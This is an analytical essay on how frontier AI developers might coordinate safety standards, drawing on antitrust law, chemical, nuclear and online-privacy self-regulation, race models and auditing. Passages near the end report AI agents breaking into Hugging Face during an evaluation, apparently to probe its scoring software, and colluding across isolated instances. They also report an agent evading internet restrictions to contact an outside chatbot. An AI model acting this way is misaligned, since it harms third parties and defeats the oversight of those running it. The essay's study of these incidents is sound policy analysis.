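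The legal risk of a common safety test falls somewhere between that of sharing warnings and that of agreeing on dates. If an industry body publishes the test and each company decides what to do with its own result, the risk is probably low. If the companies all promise not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to limit what they sell, though only in that case. A court would probably ask whether the test measured a real danger, whether outsiders could take it on equal terms, and whether a milder rule would have worked.

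In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards, and by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad one that would permit a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was openly hostile, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use it to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the law already allowed cooperation on safety, but offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was also reportedly considering new guidance.

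Guidance would give companies only limited protection. In it, the agencies explain when they expect to sue, but state governments and private companies such as Hydrolevel can sue too, and courts may consider the guidance but don't have to follow it. The Justice Department will review a specific plan in advance, but Just Security points out that this often takes months, which is too slow if a company has just discovered an attack. Even so, most of the antitrust experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, and several wanted guidance or faster reviews instead.

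Congress has considered narrower exemptions. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which concerns sharing information about risks from frontier models. Google endorsed it. The Senate bill and its House counterpart went to the Judiciary committees, and neither appears to have become law.

Representative Bob Latta had proposed broader protection in June. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives), meant for the annual defence bill, would have protected companies that shared information about AI security risks and those that exchanged information solely to coordinate ways of reducing those risks, including by delay. Senators had separately secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but in September *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption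 to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described it as something they had "sought", which suggests that it had been dropped. In late November Congress was still negotiating the bill and hoped to pass it by the end of the year.

Until the law changes, the planned authority would be safest if it wrote tests, collected accident reports and warned members about attacks, and left each company to set its own release dates. If a danger is serious enough that every developer should stop at once, the companies could ask the government to order a halt, since they may not be able to lawfully agree on one themselves.

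## Bring firms in and hold them to their word

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can write tests for their planned standards authority, but other developers will decide for themselves whether to join. Members will then have to keep to the tests even when a rival is about to release a model first. Two older industries also had to get companies to join and then keep to shared standards, each after a disaster of its own. American chemical companies adopted a shared code with almost no penalties, while nuclear operators let inspectors visit and grade their plants.

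### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry for accidents like this, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required all its members to take part.

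The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. They covered pollution, worker safety and emergencies, but set no targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

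*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox took the toxic chemical releases that plants must report under federal law, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, probably because they had more reputation to protect.

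Members did not reduce their emissions faster than other companies, and in the simplest comparison they reduced them more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could report a large reduction without doing better than companies outside the programme.

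These comparisons could make Responsible Care look worse than it is if companies that find pollution hard to reduce join to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has less to lose by joining, but that pressure does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Using this method and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

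The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the method can mislead if a company that cleans up one plant learns how to clean up its others. An earlier version of the work, also called *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It reported increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only a few of its calculations. But there is no sign in either version that the programme reduced pollution on average. King and Lenox suggest that membership might even have increased pollution by reassuring neighbours and regulators, so that companies felt less pressure to spend money on cleaning up.

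The programme has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

That estimate is probably too high. The same authors' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The reduction of 2.99 depends on an estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result passes only a weak test of statistical significance, and the slides report no clear effect on fatal accidents. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave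 a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still be worthwhile.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think accidents fell and pollution did not because companies, which had promised to reduce both, had a stronger financial interest in preventing accidents. An explosion can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some explosions cheaply by paying more attention. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so a company might save nothing by cutting them.

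From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared 1,136 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. One possible reason is that the codes listed management practices, so a plant could satisfy an auditor without cutting its emissions.

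### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear utilities feared that another accident at any plant could ruin all of them, and in December of that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

Around 2010, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were INPO's permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They studied the plant's data in advance and spent two weeks on site. Plants also send INPO data every month. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), a station with three reactors can use the data to compare them with each other, and the company's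 head office can compare its stations with the rest of the industry.

INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5. In its part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026 by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), INPO explains that it can name a troubled plant a "Special Focus" station and require it to take steps to recover. When INPO draws an important lesson from an accident or a trend, it also issues recommendations that every member must follow, and its inspectors check whether members comply.

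The public does not see the scores, but other chief executives do. According to Claims Journal (2010), they meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where those whose plants performed poorly have to answer for the results. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two Cook reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Chemical executives also put pressure on each other, but they relied on reports each company wrote about itself.

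If embarrassment fails, INPO can take a problem to a utility's board of directors. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) reports that insurers also use INPO's practices to help decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Utilities have another reason to watch each other, because under federal law all reactor owners may have to contribute to the damages after a serious accident. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this made the plants each other's insurers. He also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance.

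American reactors became more reliable. By the industry's figures, they averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (most of a year) in 1980. By the 2000s a typical reactor went that long without one. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. Operators seem to have been running plants better, but these figures don't directly measure the risk of a meltdown. INPO's inspections did not prevent acid from eating almost through the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found the hole in 2002.

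It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a model to estimate INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but any such model has to assume what would have happened without INPO. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO made today's levels of safety possible. Nieh has a reason to praise INPO, since he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections.

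INPO also had an easier task than an AI standards body would. The nuclear and chemical industries were mature, with expensive plants and reputations to lose. In 1979 most utilities sold power at regulated prices in their own territories, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. Safety also saved utilities money. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

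New nuclear companies have been less willing to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Some of these companies may join once they have a reactor to insure. INPO had eleven suppliers in the scheme and was talking to a dozen more.

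*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry-led initiatives can help make frontier AI safer. That may be right, but AI developers compete for customers and investors in a way that nuclear utilities in 1979 did not.

### Gene synthesis and the suppliers who don't screen

Gene synthesis is a younger industry, and its danger is closer to those that worry AI developers. A scientist can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post, so somebody could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check the sequence and the customer.

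The suppliers had argued about how thorough the checks should be. One group wanted a human expert to review suspicious orders, while two large companies proposed a cheaper, automated comparison with a fixed list. The consortium's protocol kept human review, which costs money and can delay an order, so a supplier that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster.

The consortium's members are usually estimated to have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. The estimate comes from the consortium itself, which gave the same figure in 2009, when its five founders were its only members. The market has changed a great deal since then, so the figure is only a rough guide to current coverage.

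Even if the figure of 80 per cent coverage is accurate, it would give much less than 80 per cent of the protection of full coverage, because someone who wants a dangerous sequence can keep looking for a supplier that will sell it. Suppose there are ten suppliers of equal size, and eight of them screen perfectly but don't warn each other. A buyer who tries one at random has a 20 per cent chance of success, and a buyer who tries five has a 78 per cent chance. By contrast, if 80 per cent of chemical plants halve their pollution, total pollution falls by about 40 per cent, which is 80 per cent of what full participation would achieve.

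Real screening isn't perfect, either. In a test they had cleared with the FBI, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. The buyer was a genuine biosecurity organization, which may have reassured some suppliers. A promise to screen evidently didn't guarantee that a supplier would stop such an order.

### A race between two developers

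AI developers have another reason to break a safety promise, because the first to release a better model may win customers from the others. Suppose two developers are racing, and each can be careful or rush. The table shows what one of them earns in each case.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 10 |
| Developer rushes | 70 | 30 |

The firms earn 50 each if both are careful but only 30 each if both rush, perhaps because accidents put customers off. So both would like an agreement to be careful. But each earns 20 more by rushing, whatever the other does, so a promise alone won't keep them careful.

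A penalty for rushing will change this if it is certain and greater than 20. With a penalty of 25, a developer that rushes against a careful rival earns 45 instead of 70, and would do better by being careful. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the average penalty is a quarter of the stated one, so the stated penalty must exceed 80. An industry body might struggle to collect that, because it is more than the 70 a developer can earn by rushing. If the body could impose at most 50, inspectors would have to catch more than 40 per cent of breaches.

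Expulsion works only if membership is valuable. If a developer would lose just 10 by leaving, the threat of expulsion would not stop it from rushing, even if inspectors caught every breach. INPO's members had more to lose because of insurance and the NRC.

The numbers don't include harm to everyone else. If two developers who both rushed would earn 60 each instead of 30, they would have no commercial reason to agree to be careful, even if their models were likely to injure thousands of people.

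### A model in which developers can refuse to promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a more complicated race, in which two developers compete for a large prize. Careful work costs more and takes longer, but a developer that rushes may have a disaster and lose everything. In a simulated population of 100 developers, those that do badly tend to copy those that do well.

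Before a race, the two developers can commit to being careful, but the commitment holds only if both agree. If one then rushes, the other developer or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to commit can rush without punishment, and a developer willing to commit will usually rush too if its rival refuses.

The results depend on how likely rushing is to cause a disaster. Suppose a developer that rushes works 1.5 times as fast. If two developers both rush, they finish in two-thirds of the time, so unless there is a disaster, each earns 1.5 times as much per month as it would if both were careful. If the chance of disaster is one in three, the advantage disappears, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. Above that, both would do better if both were careful. But a developer that rushes alone can take the whole prize, so developers still rush at any chance of disaster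 below about 78 per cent.

| Chance that rushing causes a disaster | Best for the two developers | Without commitments or penalties | With commitments and effective penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both rush | They usually rush | They usually refuse to commit, and rush |
| 33% to 78% | Both are careful | They usually rush | They rush much less often |
| Above 78% | Both are careful | They are usually careful | They are usually careful |

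Han and colleagues also tried punishing every developer that rushed, including those that had promised nothing. When punishment was effective and did the punisher little harm, developers became careful even in much of the low-risk range, where both competitors would have earned more by rushing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they prefer voluntary commitments because they leave developers free to take risks openly.

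This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster deprives a developer of its prize and harms nobody else. Under that assumption, rushing is the desirable result in a race with a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Few people outside the two companies would agree if the disaster could be an epidemic or an attack on a power grid. If the model included harm to others, developers would need to be careful at much lower levels of risk, and letting them opt out would be harder to defend.

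The model's penalties are also more reliable than real ones. In the model, developers or the institution can see every breach and slow the offender immediately, whereas an AI company has no lawful way to slow a competitor's research. Even so, some developers in the model made commitments and broke them when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. The model therefore supports the same conclusion as the two-developer example, that a promise needs a penalty behind it when developers gain by rushing. It gives much weaker support for letting developers rush without penalty if they have made no promise.

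### How developers changed their promises

AI companies' safety frameworks now allow for the possibility that a rival will rush. Anthropic said in its 2024 version that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. It argued that its own model would then add little to the risk. In its 2025 version, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

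OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it replaced its 2023 trial framework. OpenAI may now relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could hold back a model and left it to other company policies.

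With a clause like this, a developer promises to be careful as long as its rivals are. That may discourage rivals from rushing if the developer responds quickly. In the two-developer example, a company that rushes earns at a rate of 70 until its rival notices and starts rushing too, and 30 after that. If the rival takes a quarter of the race to notice, the first company earns 40, less than the 50 it would have earned by being careful. The first company earns more by rushing only if its rival takes more than half the race to notice.

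A developer may relax its safeguards because it wrongly believes a competitor has done so. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts and announce the change reduces that risk, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its 2023 promise to pause training when safeguards fell behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

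This condition is much easier to meet than OpenAI's. Anthropic doesn't have to pause if a competitor is close behind, even if that competitor has done nothing dangerous. If every developer had the same policy, only the leader could ever have to pause, and nobody would have to if the top two were close.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. A company that admits it would not pause alone is also more honest than one that leaves in place a promise it expects to break. Anthropic added regular risk reports and plans for improving safety, which outsiders can read. But these do not replace the pause, because a company can report a serious risk accurately and keep training.

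### The pauses of 2026

Despite these weaker promises, AI companies stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's largest pauses came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Several of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for success.

| Company | What it paused | Timing | Has it ended? |
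|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; announced 18 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Announced 31 August; the training pause lasted several weeks | Apparently, for the training; unclear for the evaluations |
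| OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Announced by 25 September | Unclear |

OpenAI announced the September pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

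These decisions show that a leading developer can stop work without an agreement or a legal order. Not all of its competitors stopped. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, less than a week after OpenAI announced its pause. OpenAI must have thought the risk of continuing was worse than losing some of its lead, so the payoffs in a real race do not always favour rushing.

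But the pauses were a fairly easy test of good intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported break-ins by their models, and more break-ins could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. Chemical companies had similar reasons to prevent explosions. A company has less to gain from pausing over a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, especially if the pause would last months.

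Competition can occasionally strengthen promises too. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Because both companies made the promise, each ran less risk of falling behind the other.

### Developers outside the agreements

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI, three Chinese companies with capable models, have stayed out of the international and American agreements. All three publish model weights, so other people can run the models without the company's safeguards.

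These models trail the leaders, but perhaps not by enough to ignore. In September 2026 Xiaomi said its best model scored 46.3 on an index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A model from Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, scored 45. The agreements therefore cover one Chinese developer, Zhipu, but not Xiaomi, whose model scored slightly higher.

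How much this matters depends on the harm. If signatories make their agents less likely to break into other companies' computers, break-ins will fall even if some developers do nothing. But a person who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model that is good enough, just as a buyer of dangerous DNA can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. For that kind of harm, a drafter should count the capable models outside an agreement as well as the companies inside it.

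Some developers outside these agreements have made their own safety promises. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. These also call for companies to red-team their models and be open about safety. Developers might agree more easily on a common test for dangerous capabilities than on joining a single agreement, because each group could add the test to the promises its members have already made.

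## Check whether promises are kept

A shared test for dangerous capabilities would help only if outsiders could tell which developers had run it properly. The early commercial internet had a similar problem with privacy. By the late 1990s most commercial sites were collecting personal information, and the industry wanted to regulate itself. Visitors could read a site's promises but couldn't see what it did with their data.

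### Privacy policies on the early Web

For two weeks in March 1998, 40 FTC employees searched more than 1,400 websites. They noted whether each site collected personal information and whether it told visitors anything about how it used that information. In a sample of 674 sites meant to represent American commercial sites, 92 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent gave any notice and about 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy.

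The agency repeated the exercise in early 2000 with 335 randomly chosen sites and 91 of the 100 busiest. In the random sample, 88 per cent of sites disclosed something about privacy. Part of that rise occurred because the new sample left out sites with fewer than 39,000 visitors a month. But disclosure also rose among the busiest sites, from 71 to 100 per cent.

This time FTC staff also read the policies. They checked for notice of what the site collected and why, a choice about further uses, a way for people to see or correct their data, and security. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported that only 20 per cent of the randomly sampled sites that collected personal information covered all four, and 42 per cent of the busiest sites. The marking was generous, since a site passed on security if it made any statement about it.

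Some policies were misleading. One site said it did not sell or rent user information to anyone, then listed many circumstances in which it could pass it to business partners, sponsors and others. Thomas Leary, one of the five commissioners, warned in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that merely mentioning privacy might lead visitors to think a site protected it well. If so, the rise from 14 to 88 per cent could have left some people worse informed.

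The staff could check whether a site's policy covered the four principles, but not whether the site followed it. Twenty-seven of the sites in the random sample displayed a privacy seal from an outside organization. About half of those covered all four principles, well above the 20 per cent for the whole sample, so the seals seemed to go with better policies on paper.

### Why a privacy seal attracted weaker sites

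The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year for it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, and scanned them for spyware. He compared the results for about half a million of the most visited sites.

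| | Number of sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's privacy seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. TRUSTe's seal was more common on untrustworthy sites. About 38 in every 10,000 of them had it, compared with about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites.

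TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman looked only at sites with forms and downloads. Such sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and may also be more likely to want a seal, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the members' worse results.

He blamed adverse selection. Bad sites could easily get TRUSTe's seal because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It earned a fee only when it certified a site. In its first ten years it reportedly revoked two certificates. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything.

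The share of untrustworthy members also rose as the membership grew, from none of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are approximate because Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

A more important limitation is that Edelman's study tested what people thought the seal meant rather than TRUSTe's own standard. TRUSTe had no rule about how much email a site could send, so a member could flood its customers with messages and still keep every promise it had made to TRUSTe. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, which is probably true. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims could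 be true even if the scheme still let in too many bad sites.

TRUSTe did not do all the checking it promised. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of its members between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle the complaint. Its chief executive regretted the lapses but called them isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

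BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, checked applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. That difference could be due to chance, and when Edelman compared only the more complex sites, he estimated that BBBOnLine's were more likely to be untrustworthy. The stricter checks also took time, and BBBOnLine built up a backlog. It issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the scheme to new applicants.

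### What each kind of check can find

Suppose an AI developer promises to test every new model for its ability to break into computers before anyone uses it. There are four main ways to check.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss | Who usually chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own report | Breaches that managers know about and admit | Breaches they haven't noticed or would rather hide | The company |
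| Published evidence | Missing results, weak tests, contradictions | Anything unpublished, including models that only staff use | Outside researchers, with their own funding |
| An outside audit with documents | Claims that the company's records don't support | False or missing records; changes after the audit | The company |
| Evaluators with continuing access | Skipped tests and changes of practice as they happen | Whatever the company keeps off limits | The company usually chooses; funding varies |

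An auditor can rarely examine every case, so the chance of finding a breach depends on how common breaches are. If a company skipped the promised test in 5 per cent of cases, an auditor who examined 20 cases at random would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. With 60 cases, the chance would be 95 per cent. But if there were only one breach among 1,000 cases, examining 60 would find it only 6 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore good at detecting routine carelessness but will probably miss an isolated breach, even one involving a dangerous model. As with the racing developers, a low chance of detection also makes any penalty less of a deterrent.

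Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. They regard the first as the best of current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, where auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organization rather than one model. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so for now even a good audit has to assume that the company isn't lying systematically.

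An audit can also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change a model, or the software around it, within days of the auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model is safe to use inside the company as long as it has no access to the internet. If an engineer then connected the model to the internet, that finding would lapse.

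Like TRUSTe, an AI auditor may hesitate to criticize the company that pays it. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, set standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and require people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want someone to find new ways of paying auditors that depend less on the companies. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, but most of these proposals would put more constraints on auditors.

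### How sixteen companies scored on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how well companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models or offered rewards for reporting flaws. They searched for evidence in what each of the sixteen signatories had itself published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if this material showed that it was doing what it had promised.

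The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The Forum may help its members keep promises, but those members are also the large developers that the commitments fit best.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen had published nothing that earned a point. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, apparently because they counted Palantir as zero in one calculation and 100 per cent in the other. The companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 per cent) and on red-teaming (35 per cent).

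The highest average was 92 per cent, for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, but it was raised by companies that made no models that produce either. Half the companies were in this position, and most of them got their points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

Vague promises were hard to score. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. They had to decide, for instance, what counted as "protecting children". Meta got that point for working with child-protection charities, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

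Other scorecards cover more than one set of promises. The Foundation Model Transparency Index regularly scores developers on 100 questions about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. It measures openness, so a company could score well by being frank about poor safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In both 2025 editions, the best overall grade was a C+. Grading lets experts judge quality, but their grades are harder for others to reproduce than answers to a list of yes-or-no questions.

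### When a company publishes nothing

A score of zero in the White House study can mean that a company's evidence was too weak or that the researchers found none. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, because a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. Except for the promise to publish reports, the companies had not agreed to make their evidence public.

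Meta and Amazon each earned 20 of the 30 points. Meta earned none of the three points for protecting weights, and Amazon earned one. Their scores depend on what a zero in this category means:

| | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed practice counts as absent | 20 of 30 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Undisclosed practice counts as unknown, so the question is left out | 20 of 27 (74%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |
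| The company was secretly doing everything it promised on weights | 23 of 30 (77%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |

The companies tie under the first rule. Under the second, Meta moves ahead, although it has shown the public less about its security.

Leaving out unknowns also discourages companies from admitting gaps. If Meta announced that it had no programme for detecting spies among its staff, that question would count towards its score, which would fall from 20 out of 27 to 20 out of 28. Counting undisclosed practices as absent avoids this problem, but it penalizes a company that protects its weights well and keeps the details secret. A fair scorecard would count an undisclosed practice as absent when the company has promised to publish it and otherwise give a range, which for Meta would be 67 to 77 per cent.

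An auditor could inspect a company's defences and publish only a yes or no for each of the three questions, which could narrow the range without helping thieves.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows that a company can miss an attack by its own models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. If someone had asked OpenAI on 17 July to list every break-in by its models, it might have left this one out in good faith.

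OpenAI then investigated, and Nolan reported that by 6 August it had described how the agents coordinated. It also gave access to two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and all three published reports on 26 August. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

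METR also examined why the agents carried out the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring software worked, and less at stealing the answers. This explanation is more specific than the one in Tom's Guide, whose *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not be enough to prevent another attack. OpenAI would also have to look at how its training had led the agents to put so much effort into the score.

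OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents had worked together. METR added a second opinion from outside the company, which is valuable because a company might prefer an explanation that is easy to fix. But METR arrived after the event and depended on OpenAI's records. It also had an obvious place to start, because the victim had noticed. Nobody outside a company would notice if a model merely deceived the company's engineers or got around a safeguard on an internal system. An evaluator would need to be inside the company already to find that kind of failure.

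### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to host evaluators of this kind. The first one Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own four conditions for an outside evaluator are expertise, enough access, freedom to publish and financial independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Accenture does not appear to meet the last condition.

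METR is a stronger choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

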